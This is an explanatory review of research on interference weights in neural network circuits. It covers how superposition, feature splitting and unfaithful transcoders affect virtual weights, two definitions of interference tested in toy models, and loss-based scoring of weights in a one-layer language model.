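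The unused weight of 0.64 is more than four times the largest overlap that one target typically has by chance in the earlier example with a million random directions. But superposition does not cause this weight, because the three underlying directions are orthogonal and fit in three dimensions. A researcher could look for such cases by grouping similar targets and counting again. The legal source often co-activates with the group as a whole, while an unrelated source would not. This argument is geometric, and the published 18L count does not separate split features from unrelated ones.

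A related problem, feature absorption, occurs when a narrow feature takes over some of the cases a broader feature would otherwise cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles. An earlier feature for New York would never be active together with this city feature, although New York is a city. The transcoder may create this exception by giving the city feature a read direction that points partly away from New York. The global graph would then show a strong inhibitory weight, and the test with the threshold would confirm that the weight keeps the city feature off. But the weight might reflect only how the dictionary divides cities among its features, with no corresponding inhibition in the model.

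### Transcoders that compute something else

A transcoder can also reach the right output by a different route from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy model whose workings the researchers knew exactly. They set its weights by hand to compute a logical function of four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$:

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

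XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The model's first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. Each input, intermediate result and output has its own direction, so the model has no superposition.

The CLT reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without ever activating a feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features detected combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, as a lookup table would. The real model, however, needs the second layer's neuron to produce the final answer.

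Any nonzero virtual weight into those inactive second-layer features would count as unused. That label would be accurate for this CLT, but it would give no information about superposition in the model, which has none. It would also suggest that the layers don't interact, but the model's second layer uses the first layer's results.

The usual training objective encourages such shortcuts. The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on a feature's activation and the combined length of all its write directions. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 at each of four layers, the combined length is $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$. Four separate features, each writing one such vector, have a total length of 4. If the activations are small and equal, the penalty for the single feature is therefore about half as large, so training can produce that feature even if the model computes the four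 contributions in separate steps.

It is harder to tell how often this happens in language models, because nobody knows their true circuits. Ameisen and colleagues tested their 18L dictionaries by disturbing a feature and comparing the effects in the original model and the replacement model. One layer later, the two effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the gap grew considerably over further layers. The largest dictionaries, where rare features make unused weights most common, showed signs of being slightly less faithful.

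The weight from the token "IN" to the output token "utions" in the one-layer model avoids both problems. Tokens and outputs come from a fixed vocabulary, so there are no split features, and the direct path between them does not pass through a transcoder. This is the largest direct-path weight from "IN" to any output token, yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set. Turner and colleagues see no reason why training would make the weight large if it could set each virtual weight separately. This makes the example stronger evidence for superposition than any unused weight between two learned features. But the weight does not meet the count's definition of unused, because a logit has no threshold and "IN" changes the score of "utions" every time it appears.

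A weight's use and its function can thus come in all four combinations, though the evidence for each is uneven:

| Case | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Used and functional | In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a "6 + 9" feature feeds features for sums ending in 5 | Both are active on "36+59=". Reversing the "6 + 9" feature spreads the model's answers over a range of about 5. |
| Used but interference | In the one-layer model, "IN" raises the score of "utions" | "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, so any effect on the prediction makes it worse. |
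| Unused but functional | In the one-layer model, a whitespace token keeps the newline feature off | The negative whitespace weights are helpful. That some of these tokens never co-activate with the feature is an inference. |
| Unused and interference | In 18L, a very large positive weight joins two features that never co-activate | The direct connection had no effect in 150 million tokens. Superposition is the suspected cause, but splitting and an unfaithful CLT remain possible. |

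## What makes a weight interference: two definitions tested in toy models

A definition of interference therefore needs a criterion other than co-activation. Well before researchers had a definition, a pattern in the output weights of two small language models led them to suspect that interference weights existed.

### Weights that two models share

In 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team trained two one-layer language models that differed only in their random starting weights. They then trained sparse autoencoders on each model's MLP activations. In a one-layer model, an MLP feature affects the logits almost linearly, so the team could compute a fixed weight from each feature to every next token. Olah and colleagues trace much of their thinking about interference to these output weights.

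One feature was active on Hebrew text. Its output weights formed a large hump around zero and a much smaller, separate group at larger positive values. The tokens in the smaller group were Hebrew characters and the fragments the model assembles them from, which are sensible predictions in Hebrew text.

A feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, was harder to interpret because no clear gap separated its group of sensible tokens on the right from the hump. Many base64 fragments also occur in ordinary text. For example, "fr" is an abbreviation for French, so a model should raise its score only slightly. The useful weights therefore range from large to small, and the small ones are mixed in with the rest.

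Comparing the two models was more informative. For each feature in one model, the team looked for the feature in the other that was active on the same tokens. The activations of the two Arabic-script features had a correlation of 0.91, but their output weights had a correlation of only 0.23. In a scatter plot of one model's output weights against the other's, Arabic tokens had high weights in both models, while the other tokens showed no clear pattern.

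In an extreme case, two features responded to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392". Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their output weights were negatively correlated. Only the full stop, the correct next token, had a high weight in both.

A natural explanation is that both models learned the useful connections from the same data, whereas the accidental ones depend on how each model happened to arrange its features. Agreement between models is therefore evidence that a connection is useful, but not proof. Stevinson and colleagues found that networks trained on strongly correlated inputs arranged their classes in nearly the same way, so two such networks would also share much of their interference.

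### Two definitions

Olah and colleagues give two formal definitions. Let $U$ be the matrix of observed virtual weights, with $U_{ij}$ the weight from source $j$ to target $i$. The first definition compares $U$ with an ideal matrix $U^*$, which contains the weights training would find if it could set every entry separately instead of passing all of them through a narrow residual stream. Interference is the difference:

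$$U = U^* + \underbrace{(U - U^*)}_{\text{interference}}$$

The second definition looks at what each weight does to the loss $L$, the model's average error. Setting one weight to zero changes the loss by

$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(U \text{ with } U_{ij} = 0) - L(U)$$

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* adopts the definition that a weight is real if the loss rises and interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

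The first definition divides every weight into a real part and an interference part, while the second puts the whole weight on one side or the other. A simplified case shows how this leads to different answers. Suppose a source is active with strength 1, the target is above its threshold, and all the target's other inputs are correct. If the observed weight is $w$ and the ideal weight is $w^*$, the squared error is $(w - w^*)^2$. Without the weight it is $w^{*2}$. Therefore

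$$\Delta L = w^{*2} - (w - w^*)^2 = w\,(2w^* - w)$$

| Ideal weight | Observed weight | Interference, first definition | $\Delta L$ | Second definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.04 | interference |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.08 | real |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.07 | interference |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | nothing to remove |

The definitions agree on the first row. In the third, the model should have a connection, but the observed weight is more than twice its ideal size, so no connection would be better. The last row is a connection the model should have but lacks. The first definition counts this gap as interference, but the second does not because there is no weight to remove.

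The definitions can also disagree about a weight whose ideal value is zero. Suppose a target should copy feature $a$, and it has a weight of 1 from $a$ and no bias. It also has accidental weights of +0.5 from feature $b$ and −0.5 from feature $c$. On 100 inputs, $a$ is active with strength 1. On 8 of them, $b$ and $c$ are both active with strength 1, and each is active without the other on one more.

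| Weights removed | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| The weight from $b$ | 2.25 |
| The weight from $c$ | 2.25 |
| Both | 0 |

The two accidental weights usually cancel each other out. Removing only one leaves the other uncancelled, so the second definition classifies both as real. The first definition classifies both as interference, and removing both does bring the error to zero.

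### What an ideal weight would be

The first definition is closer to the intuitive idea, but the ideal weights are hard to specify. Olah and colleagues describe interference weights as the ones that would disappear if someone fine-tuned the expanded model, giving every connection its own parameter, though they qualify this description in several ways.

Dictionary features rarely respond to only one thing. If a feature for Hebrew is also slightly active on something else, a small weight that makes no sense for Hebrew may still reduce the loss, so training would need a small penalty to remove it. If training can adjust more than one matrix, it may use the extra capacity to change the features themselves, perhaps packing new ones into superposition. It may also learn useful connections that the original model lacked, or restore weights that compression had shrunk. These last two changes are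 legitimate under the first definition, but they make the ideal model better than the one under study, not just easier to interpret.

Unused weights also have no single ideal value. When the target stays off over a range of weights, the loss is the same across that range. For example, the ideal weight between two features that are never active together could be 0 or −1. A small penalty would make 0 the ideal weight, but adding one is the researcher's choice and isn't determined by the data.

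The second definition treats an unused positive weight as interference because removing it changes nothing. An unused negative weight is real if it helps by keeping the target off. Both definitions therefore give the same result as a count of co-activations for many unused weights, but not for inhibitory ones.

Counting also takes far less storage and computation. The first definition requires storing and training one number for every pair of features. At two bytes each, the 47 trillion weights in the largest 18L dictionary would take 94 terabytes. The second doesn't require storing them all, but it does require measuring the loss separately for each one. Anthropic already trains CLTs with tens of millions of features, and Olah and colleagues worry that billions will eventually be needed. They think researchers should be able to apply the definitions to a small number of weights in a large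 model, as a check on methods that take less computation.

They also hope that separating the two kinds of weight will make it possible to ignore interference when studying alignment, which is whether a model's aims match what its developers intended. They consider this likely, or at least roughly right, but say it needs serious scrutiny. Studies of adversarial attacks would still have to consider interference, because these attacks may exploit it.

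### A hundred features in twenty dimensions

Toy models make the definitions testable, because the researcher knows every feature and can afford to remove every weight. Olah and colleagues started from the network that Elhage and colleagues had used to study how features share dimensions:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

The network's original purpose was to show how the columns of $W$ are arranged. It can also represent the simple copying circuit described earlier, with virtual weights $U = W^T W$ and an ideal matrix that is zero off the diagonal.

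The first model had 100 features, 20 dimensions and a feature density of 0.02, so each input activated two features on average. Of its 10,000 virtual weights, 100 belonged to the intended circuit. The researchers stopped training early because the result looked more like the 2023 language model.

A histogram of the weights resembled the one for the Hebrew feature, with a broad hump around zero and a small separate group on the right. This time the researchers could measure each weight's effect on the loss and use it to tell the real weights from the interference. They also trained a second model from a different random seed and plotted its weights against those of the first. The real weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. When the models were fully trained, the real weights agreed perfectly, and the interference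 weights became more orderly but still did not match.

The clean gap is roughly what geometry predicts. For 100 unit vectors in 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps between different features add up to at least 400. Spread over 9,900 entries, that total gives a typical overlap of 0.2, compared with 1 for a feature's own weight. A simple size cut-off would therefore work fairly well in this model.

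Interference weights can also form regular patterns. When Olah and colleagues fully trained similar models at a density of 0.25, the interference weights clustered at a few values, corresponding to the angles of a pentagon. A regular pattern in a weight histogram is therefore not evidence that the weights do anything useful.

### When real weights are small

The base64 feature called for a harder test, in which useful weights and interference overlap in size. The researchers replaced the copying task with a less trivial circuit:

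$$y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v)$$

Here $A$ is a random matrix of intended connections and $v$ is a bias of −0.1 on every output. The network that imitates this circuit has separate matrices for compressing the features and reading them back, since $A$ need not be symmetric:

$$h = W_{\text{down}}\,x, \qquad y' = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}}\,h + b)$$

The experiment compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions. $A$ consisted of eight blocks of 16 features, with connections only inside the blocks. About a tenth of the possible connections in each block were present, with strengths drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Each input feature was active 30 percent of the time.

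These settings produce about 205 intended connections among 16,384 virtual weights. The network can only approximate this circuit because it has just 16 dimensions. They limit it to 16 independent patterns of connection, an average of two per block, while each block contains about 26 scattered connections. An average input also activates 38 features at once, more than twice the number of dimensions.

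In the trained network, the real weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, partly because many of the intended connections are weak. Suppose the network reproduced all 205 intended weights exactly and the interference weights followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. A cut-off of 0.3 would keep about 144 of the intended weights along with 1,080 interference weights. Raising it to 0.6 would leave only 22 interference weights but would discard 123 of the 205 intended ones.

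Finding a toy model that behaved this way took some searching. In many settings, two networks trained from different seeds either learned the same arrangement, so that even their interference agreed, or learned arrangements too different for the comparison to be informative. The block structure helped prevent the first outcome. Olah and colleagues did not find a setting in which the desired behavior survived full training. The experiment shows that overlap in size can occur, but provides little evidence about how often to expect it.

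The toy model offers some support for the second definition, because a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether the weight belonged to the circuit the network was meant to learn. Researchers studying a language model have no intended circuit to check against.

### Four cheap substitutes

Measuring the loss for every weight is impractical in a large model, so Olah and colleagues tested four cheaper scores. Arora, Acharya and colleagues later wrote them out when they repeated the experiment in *Matryoshka Attribution* (2026). With $x_j$ the activation of the source and $\hat y_i$ that of the target, the scores are:

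- Raw weight: $U_{ij}$
- Expected attribution: $U_{ij}$ times the average of $x_j$, counting $x_j$ as zero whenever the target is off
- Target-weighted attribution: $U_{ij} \times \mathbb{E}[\hat y_i x_j]\,/\,\mathbb{E}[\hat y_i]$
- Frequency: the fraction of inputs on which both source and target are active

Target-weighted attribution gives more credit to a source that is active when the target is strongly active. An invented example with three connections, measured on 1,000 tokens, shows how much the choice of score matters. The source always has strength 1 when active. The target's activations across all tokens add up to 100 for connection B and 50 for connection C.

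| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tokens with source active | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| Target on those tokens | always off | on for 80, at strength 0.1 | on for all 20, at strength 2 |
| Frequency | 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Expected attribution | 0 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| Target-weighted attribution | 0 | 0.024 | 0.24 |

Connection A ranks first by raw weight and last by every other score. B ranks first on frequency and expected attribution because its source is common, but its target is barely active on those tokens. C accounts for most of its target's activity, and only target-weighted attribution ranks it first. If A had a weight of −0.9 that kept its target off, its last three scores would still be zero.

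To compare the scores, the researchers treated a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They first plotted precision (the share of selected weights that are real) against recall (the share of real weights that are selected). They then replaced recall with the summed loss effects of the selected weights, because they judged that missing one important weight is worse than missing many trivial ones. The scores that take little compute looked much more promising on this measure.

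Although the cut-off is small, it can class many intended connections as interference, depending on how the loss is computed. In the 128-feature model, a correctly sized weight $w$ has a loss effect of roughly $0.1\,w^2$, ignoring thresholds and errors in the other inputs. If the loss is summed over all 128 outputs, weights above about 0.03 count as real. If it is averaged over the outputs, a weight has to exceed about 0.36, and more than a third of the intended connections would count as interference. How well a score performs could therefore depend on which standard it is tested against.

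Adding up individual effects also assumes that weights act independently. In the earlier example with features $b$ and $c$, the two accidental weights would add 0.035 to the total per input, although the model performs better with both removed.

### Learning which weights to keep

Arora and colleagues object to the single-weight test for this reason. They propose ranking the weights and measuring the loss when only the top $k$ are kept, for every $k$. In the example, keeping only the weight from $a$ gives zero error, and adding either of the other two increases the error.

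Their method, Matryoshka attribution, learns the ranking directly. Each weight has a score, which starts at zero. At every training step, the method picks a random budget $k$ and turns the scores $S$ into a mask of values between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha = \sigma(S + c_k), \qquad \sum \alpha = k$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $c_k$ is a constant, the same for all weights, chosen so that the mask adds up to the budget. The method multiplies each weight by its mask value, measures the loss and adjusts the scores to reduce it, so a weight's score depends on its effect in combination with the others. A larger budget raises every mask value, so the weights kept under a small budget remain under a larger one. One set of scores therefore ranks the weights for every budget.

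Arora and colleagues rebuilt the 128-feature toy model with the same block structure, densities and bias. Their only change was to freeze the compressing matrix at its starting values, so training could adjust only how the network reads the features back. After trying various other settings, they found that this one consistently reproduced the behavior that Olah and colleagues described. That they needed this change is another sign that the behavior depends on details of training. Freezing the matrix also rules out the kind of orderly arrangement that training can produce when it controls both matrices.

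They trained each method for 3,000 steps and compared Matryoshka attribution with the scores that take little compute and with Expected Gradients, which estimates a weight's importance from the slope of the loss at random points between the full model and one with all the weights at zero. Matryoshka attribution and Expected Gradients both did far better than the simpler scores, including on the tests Olah and colleagues had used. Both came close to the best possible result on precision against the summed loss effects.

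A gradient-based method was best at recovering the connections in the intended matrix $A$, but Matryoshka attribution with the Adam optimizer gave the best results when only the top-ranked weights were kept. It also ranked the interference weights by how much harm they did, and at some budgets the reduced model had a lower loss than the full trained network. So finding the intended circuit and finding the best set of weights are different tasks in practice, as the two definitions suggest.

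The reduced model's lower loss is direct evidence that some of the weights were harmful in combination. But the reduced matrix generally has rank above 16, so the original network, which passes through only 16 dimensions, could not implement it. The comparison also favors Matryoshka attribution, which trains on nearly the same quantity that the final test measures, while the simpler scores need only averages. Matryoshka attribution also keeps one score per weight, which means 16,384 scores here and 47 trillion for the largest 18L dictionary, so it faces the same obstacle as the first definition.

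### One weight for two connections

These toy models differ most from a language model in that researchers know the toy features in advance. In a language model, researchers must first find the features using a dictionary, and the dictionary's errors affect both the weights and any attempt to sort them.

Olah and colleagues also considered a more ambitious approach, recovering the intended weights instead of sorting the observed ones. Compressed sensing reconstructs a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much shorter list of measurements. It seems suited to the weights in a global graph, since the intended weights should be sparse and the network stores them in compressed form. But it requires linear measurements, meaning that each observed weight must be a weighted sum of the intended ones.

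The earlier doubling example, in which two opposite features share a single weight of 2, breaks this requirement. Projecting the two intended connections into the shared dimension and adding them up gives $2 + 2 = 4$, which would quadruple both features. With the correct weight of 2, the virtual weights are

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two interference weights are as large as the real ones, so the arrangement depends on the ReLU at the output. Shi and colleagues show that as two such features become rarer, a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while any linear readout misses at least half of each feature's variation.

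The mismatch grows with the number of features. If three feature directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane and the network must again double each feature, multiplying every vector in the plane by 2 is enough. An active feature then has a reading of 2, and the other two have readings of −1, which the ReLU removes. The sum of the three separate doublings would multiply every vector by 3. For a million features spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions, the sum would be about 977 times too large.

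One could treat the shared multiplication as the real unit and say that dividing it among the features makes no sense. Olah and colleagues find this view tempting for two opposite features, which share the multiplication perfectly. It is less natural when directions overlap only in part, as in their 128-feature model, because the connections then share only some of their weight and need different values.

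## Interference weights measured in a one-layer language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson applied the loss test from the toy models to thousands of weights in a small trained transformer. As far as they know, nobody had previously used the training loss to identify a specific interference weight in a trained transformer.

### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million weights

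The newline feature comes from this model. Its single layer has four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons, and its residual stream has 256 dimensions. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and processes up to 1,024 tokens at a time. About 2.1 million of its 2.9 million parameters only turn tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into logits at the output. Turner and colleagues trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code, and stopped while the loss was still falling.

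The researchers leave out the step that rescales the residual stream in most transformers. Every path through the model is therefore a fixed product of matrices, and the virtual weights are the same for all inputs. A transcoder with 4,096 features replaces the MLP. It only approximates the MLP, so they add its error back on each token as a correction, which makes the expanded model's output identical to the original's. They score only the weights, not the correction.

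The expansion has six families of weights. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, or 5,120 in all:

| Family | Size | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21 million |
| Tokens to logits, through attention | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 84 million |
| Tokens to features, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21 million |
| Tokens to features, through attention | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 84 million |
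| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 17 million |
| Tokens to tokens, setting how strongly one attends to another | 4 heads × 5,120 × 5,120 | 105 million |

There are about 331 million weights in total, more than a hundred times the number of parameters that determine them. If the directions were random, a token's typical alignment with a logit would be about 0.06, but its best alignment would be about 0.22.

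### Effectiveness and helpfulness

The researchers score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the model's output probabilities, whether or not the effect is an improvement. It estimates how far apart the output distributions with and without the weight are, by a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its unit is the nat, as it is for the loss. If the loss rises by 1 nat, the probability of the right token has fallen by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

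For a weight $w$ that leads into the logit of token $j$,

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$. If the source is a token, $s$ is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is close to zero when token $j$ is nearly impossible or nearly certain, so even a large weight is ineffective if other inputs make its target very improbable whenever the source is present.

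The average in the formula does not depend on $w$, so one pass through the text is enough to compute it for every pair of source and target, with the multiplication by $w^2/2$ done at the end. This makes it practical to score all the weights. Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens.

Helpfulness is the $\Delta L$ of the second definition of interference, the average rise in the loss after removing the weight. On one token, removing a weight into logit $j$ changes the loss by

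$$\Delta \ell = \log\!\big(1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if } j \text{ is the right next token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The logarithm accounts for the change in the total used to normalize the probabilities. It is always negative for a positive weight, because lowering one token's score leaves more probability for the others. A positive weight therefore helps only if its target is the correct token often enough to offset this effect.

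Take an invented weight of 1 whose source is present on one token in 1,000. On those tokens, the model gives the target a probability of 20 percent. The effectiveness is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1^2 \times 0.001 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.00008 \text{ nats per token}$$

For helpfulness, the logarithm is $\log(1 - 0.2 \times 0.632) = -0.135$. If the target is right on 20 percent of the source's tokens, the second term averages 0.2. Removing the weight then raises the loss by 0.065 on those tokens and by 0.000065 over all tokens, so the weight is helpful. If the target is right only 10 percent of the time, the sum is −0.035 and the weight is harmful. The table compares these cases with a larger weight to a target that is almost impossible and never right, in millionths of a nat per token:

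| Weight | Target's probability | Target is right | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% of the time | 80 | 65 |
| 1 | 20% | 10% of the time | 80 | −35 |
| 3 | 0.01% | never | 0.45 | −0.1 |

The largest weight has by far the smallest effect. The first two weights have the same effectiveness even though one improves the predictions and the other makes them worse.

The effectiveness of a weight into a feature combines the removal test described for the newline feature with the receiving feature's output weights. Weights that set attention need a different calculation, because attending less to one token means attending more to the others. Removing such a weight has an effect only if the token's contribution differs from the average of everything the head attends to.

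Measuring helpfulness takes much more computation for these internal weights, because the loss has to be measured again for each one. A weight also typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it takes a lot of text to establish even the sign of its average effect. The researchers therefore measured helpfulness only for their worked examples and for random samples, using about a billion tokens for each sampled weight.

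### Completing ACETYLCHOLINE

The training text includes academic paper titles in capital letters. In one title, after "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", which completes the name of a neurotransmitter.

None of the three paths to the output would produce "E" on its own. The direct path, from the current token and its position, raises "Mrs" the most, attention raises "ely" the most, and the MLP raises "ATION" the most. But "E" gets a fairly high score from all three. For example, if each path added 5 to its top token, 0 to the other two paths' top tokens, and 3 to "E", then "E" would total 9 and the other three tokens would total 5 each.

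The direct path is the sum of a weight from "IN" and a weight from the position. The largest weight from "IN" is the one to "utions" described earlier. In the training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so the second term in the formula for helpfulness is always zero and the logarithm is always negative. The weight therefore makes the prediction slightly worse every time "IN" appears.

When an output token is never the right answer while a feature is active, the feature and token are the output-side counterpart of two features that are never active together. But unlike a feature, a logit has no threshold to block harmful interference.

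The weight does little harm, though, because other paths lower the score of "utions" so much that its probability stays tiny. The weight is also only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". It is a much bigger problem for someone reading the global graph than for the model.

Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness gives a more sensible list. "T" correctly comes first and "E" second, since "T" follows "IN" more often than "E" does. The others near the top are also capitalized and could plausibly continue a word. For these top few weights, the ranking largely agrees with a ranking by helpfulness.

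The effectiveness of the weights from "IN" varies by ten orders of magnitude, and the median is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. The values form a continuum, so there is no natural cutoff between effective and ineffective weights. Raw weights are much less spread out, with a median about a third of the largest, so many weights look nearly as important as the top one even though their effects differ enormously.

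### A Chinese feature and a French one

Some large weights are informative. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, which presumably entered the training data through code files, since the researchers kept only documents labeled as English or as code. The model has a small vocabulary that lacks most Chinese characters, so it builds them from tokens that each hold one or more bytes. The feature's largest positive weights go to the East Asian full stop and to tokens that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights go to Latin-script tokens such as "European" and "fran".

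This feature's large weights are quite helpful, and ranking them by effectiveness hardly changes the top of the list, so someone who looked only at the raw weights would have understood the feature correctly.

Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights are to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective or harmful. Arabic script is so improbable after a French word that even a large weight barely changes the output.

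The difference may come from how many tokens each feature promotes. Only a few byte tokens can begin a Chinese character, so the Chinese feature can give each of them a large weight. Thousands of tokens can follow a French word, so the French feature should give most of them only a small weight, which an accidental weight can easily exceed. Olah and colleagues described a similar contrast between the Hebrew and base64 features in the earlier one-layer models. Turner and colleagues do not test this explanation.

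Ranking the French feature's weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but it leaves many harmful weights among the helpful ones near the top. This follows from the definition of effectiveness, because a token that is plausible after a French word but usually wrong is still probable enough for its weight to count as effective, as with the harmful weight of 1 in the invented example.

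### Helpful and harmful weights across the model

A few features chosen as illustrations may not be typical, so Turner and colleagues also sampled 1,111 weights from all six families. The sample covered the whole range of effectiveness, with extra weights from the extremes.

Helpful and harmful weights appeared at every raw size. Effectiveness separated them better, but only at the high end, where all the weights were helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Only some families had such a gap in raw size. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the effectiveness range, and the least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss.

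One would expect this pattern, because training puts strong pressure on a harmful weight with a large effect on the output and almost none on one with a tiny effect. A high effectiveness score is therefore good evidence that a weight is useful in this model, while a middling score is little evidence either way.

The researchers then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used for scoring:

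| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.000146 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.0107 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.0702 |

The full model has a loss of 3.38 nats, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 3.4 percent for the right token. Removing 85 percent of the weights lowered that probability to about 3.2 percent. Removing weights in order of raw size was much worse at every level of removal, and it was also worse within each family except the negative weights from features to logits.

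Even in the last row, each removed weight has an effectiveness of less than a billionth of a nat, but there are 282 million of them, and together they have a noticeable effect. Keeping only 1 percent of the weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, sharply reduced performance.

### How many weights the model needs

Pruning by effectiveness keeps some harmful weights and discards some helpful ones, so a better criterion might leave fewer weights. To estimate how many it would leave, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of a second random sample of 7,765 weights. Judged by their average helpfulness, 47.6 percent helped, about 13 percent had no measurable effect, and the rest did harm. Some of the averages are too close to zero for their sign to be certain, but the clearly helpful weights still made up tens of percent of the sample.

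If 47.6 percent of the virtual weights help, that is about 158 million weights, more than 50 times the number of parameters in the original model. Nobody can read that many connections one at a time, so even a perfect filter for interference would leave the graph unreadable.

However, a small minority of weights provides most of the help. In the sample, the helpful weights had a combined effect about 13 times that of the harmful ones. The most helpful 2.43 percent of weights accounted for 90 percent of the helpful effect, and the most helpful 13.6 percent accounted for 99 percent. For the full model, these shares come to about 8 million and 45 million weights.

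Eight million seems much more manageable, at less than three times the number of parameters, but losing the missing 10 percent may increase the loss substantially. If the sample is representative, the effects of all the helpful weights in the model add up to about 6.1 nats. A tenth of that is 0.6 nats, almost nine times the increase from removing the least effective 85 percent. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that individual effects are additive, and they are not.

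The estimate of 2.43 percent also depends on just 189 sampled weights. A sample this small can easily miss a few weights with very large effects. If it did, the true share needed for 90 percent of the help would be even smaller.

Turner and colleagues suspect that no other way of scoring the weights would do much better, because pruning by effectiveness already leaves about the same share of weights as are counted as helpful. But, as they partly acknowledge, accidental weights that cancel each other, like those in the earlier toy example, can each look helpful even though removing them together would improve the model. The share of helpful weights is therefore not a firm lower limit on the share a readable graph must keep.

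The toy-model results of Arora and colleagues give some reason to expect improvement. Their learned ranking, which accounts for joint effects, did far better than expected attribution, a score that closely resembles effectiveness. But their toy network imitated a circuit with only about 200 connections, so there was a small set of weights to find. It is unclear whether the language model has a similarly small set. Learning one score for each of its 331 million weights should be feasible, so an experiment could settle the question for this model.

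### Why almost every weight has some effect

About 95 percent of the virtual weights have an effectiveness above zero. This does not contradict the count in 18L, where most weights went unused, because the two figures measure different things in very different models.

The 18L count covers weights from one feature to another, and the one-layer model has none of these. In the three families that lead into logits, any weight whose source ever appears has some effect, since the model gives every token a probability above zero. The weights in a fourth family, which set attention, also don't have to push a feature over a threshold to have an effect. These four families contain 68 percent of all the weights.

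The remaining 32 percent lead into features, which do have thresholds. Even if these two families contained every weight with zero effectiveness, only about 15 percent of their weights would have no effect.

The size of the dictionary explains much of the rest. Suppose that 20 of the 4,096 features are active on an average token, and that a given token makes up 1/4,096 of the text. If they occurred independently, the token and an average feature would coincide about 640 times in 537 million tokens. By the same calculation, two average features in the largest 18L dictionary would coincide 0.012 times in 150 million tokens. Positions are even more common than tokens, since each of the 1,024 occurs about 524,000 times in the text used for scoring.

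The scoring method also counts inhibitory connections, such as those into the newline feature, that a co-activation count would miss.

The researchers could remove the least effective 45 percent of the weights with almost no change in the loss, even though most of those weights had an effectiveness above zero. So in both models a large share of the weights hardly matters on real text, but in the one-layer model most of these weights have a tiny effect instead of none.

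### Looking for a better basis

Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference weights is necessary but not sufficient for reading a model's global circuits. They attribute the remaining difficulty to the basis, the set of units that the weights connect. The same computation can require many weights in one basis and only a few in another.

They suggest that the model may sort tokens into groups such as languages or parts of speech. For example, a simple rule might be that a token ending a word makes a token beginning a new word more likely. If 1,000 tokens end words and 2,000 begin them, a graph of individual tokens needs two million weights to express this rule. All of these weights could be helpful, so removing interference would not reduce their number. A graph with one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word" needs only a single connection, plus a list of the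 tokens in each group.

This is a plausible account of why so many weights are helpful, but the study does not show that such a basis exists for the whole model. Language also contains many facts about particular tokens, such as the endings that can follow "IN", and the model would need to store those separately under any grouping.

Some helpful weights may be by-products of superposition. Prieto and colleagues showed that overlap between related words can strengthen the right signal. Such a weight would lower the loss and count as real, so the 47.6 percent may include connections that reflect how the model packs related tokens together. A basis that represented those relations directly might need far fewer weights.

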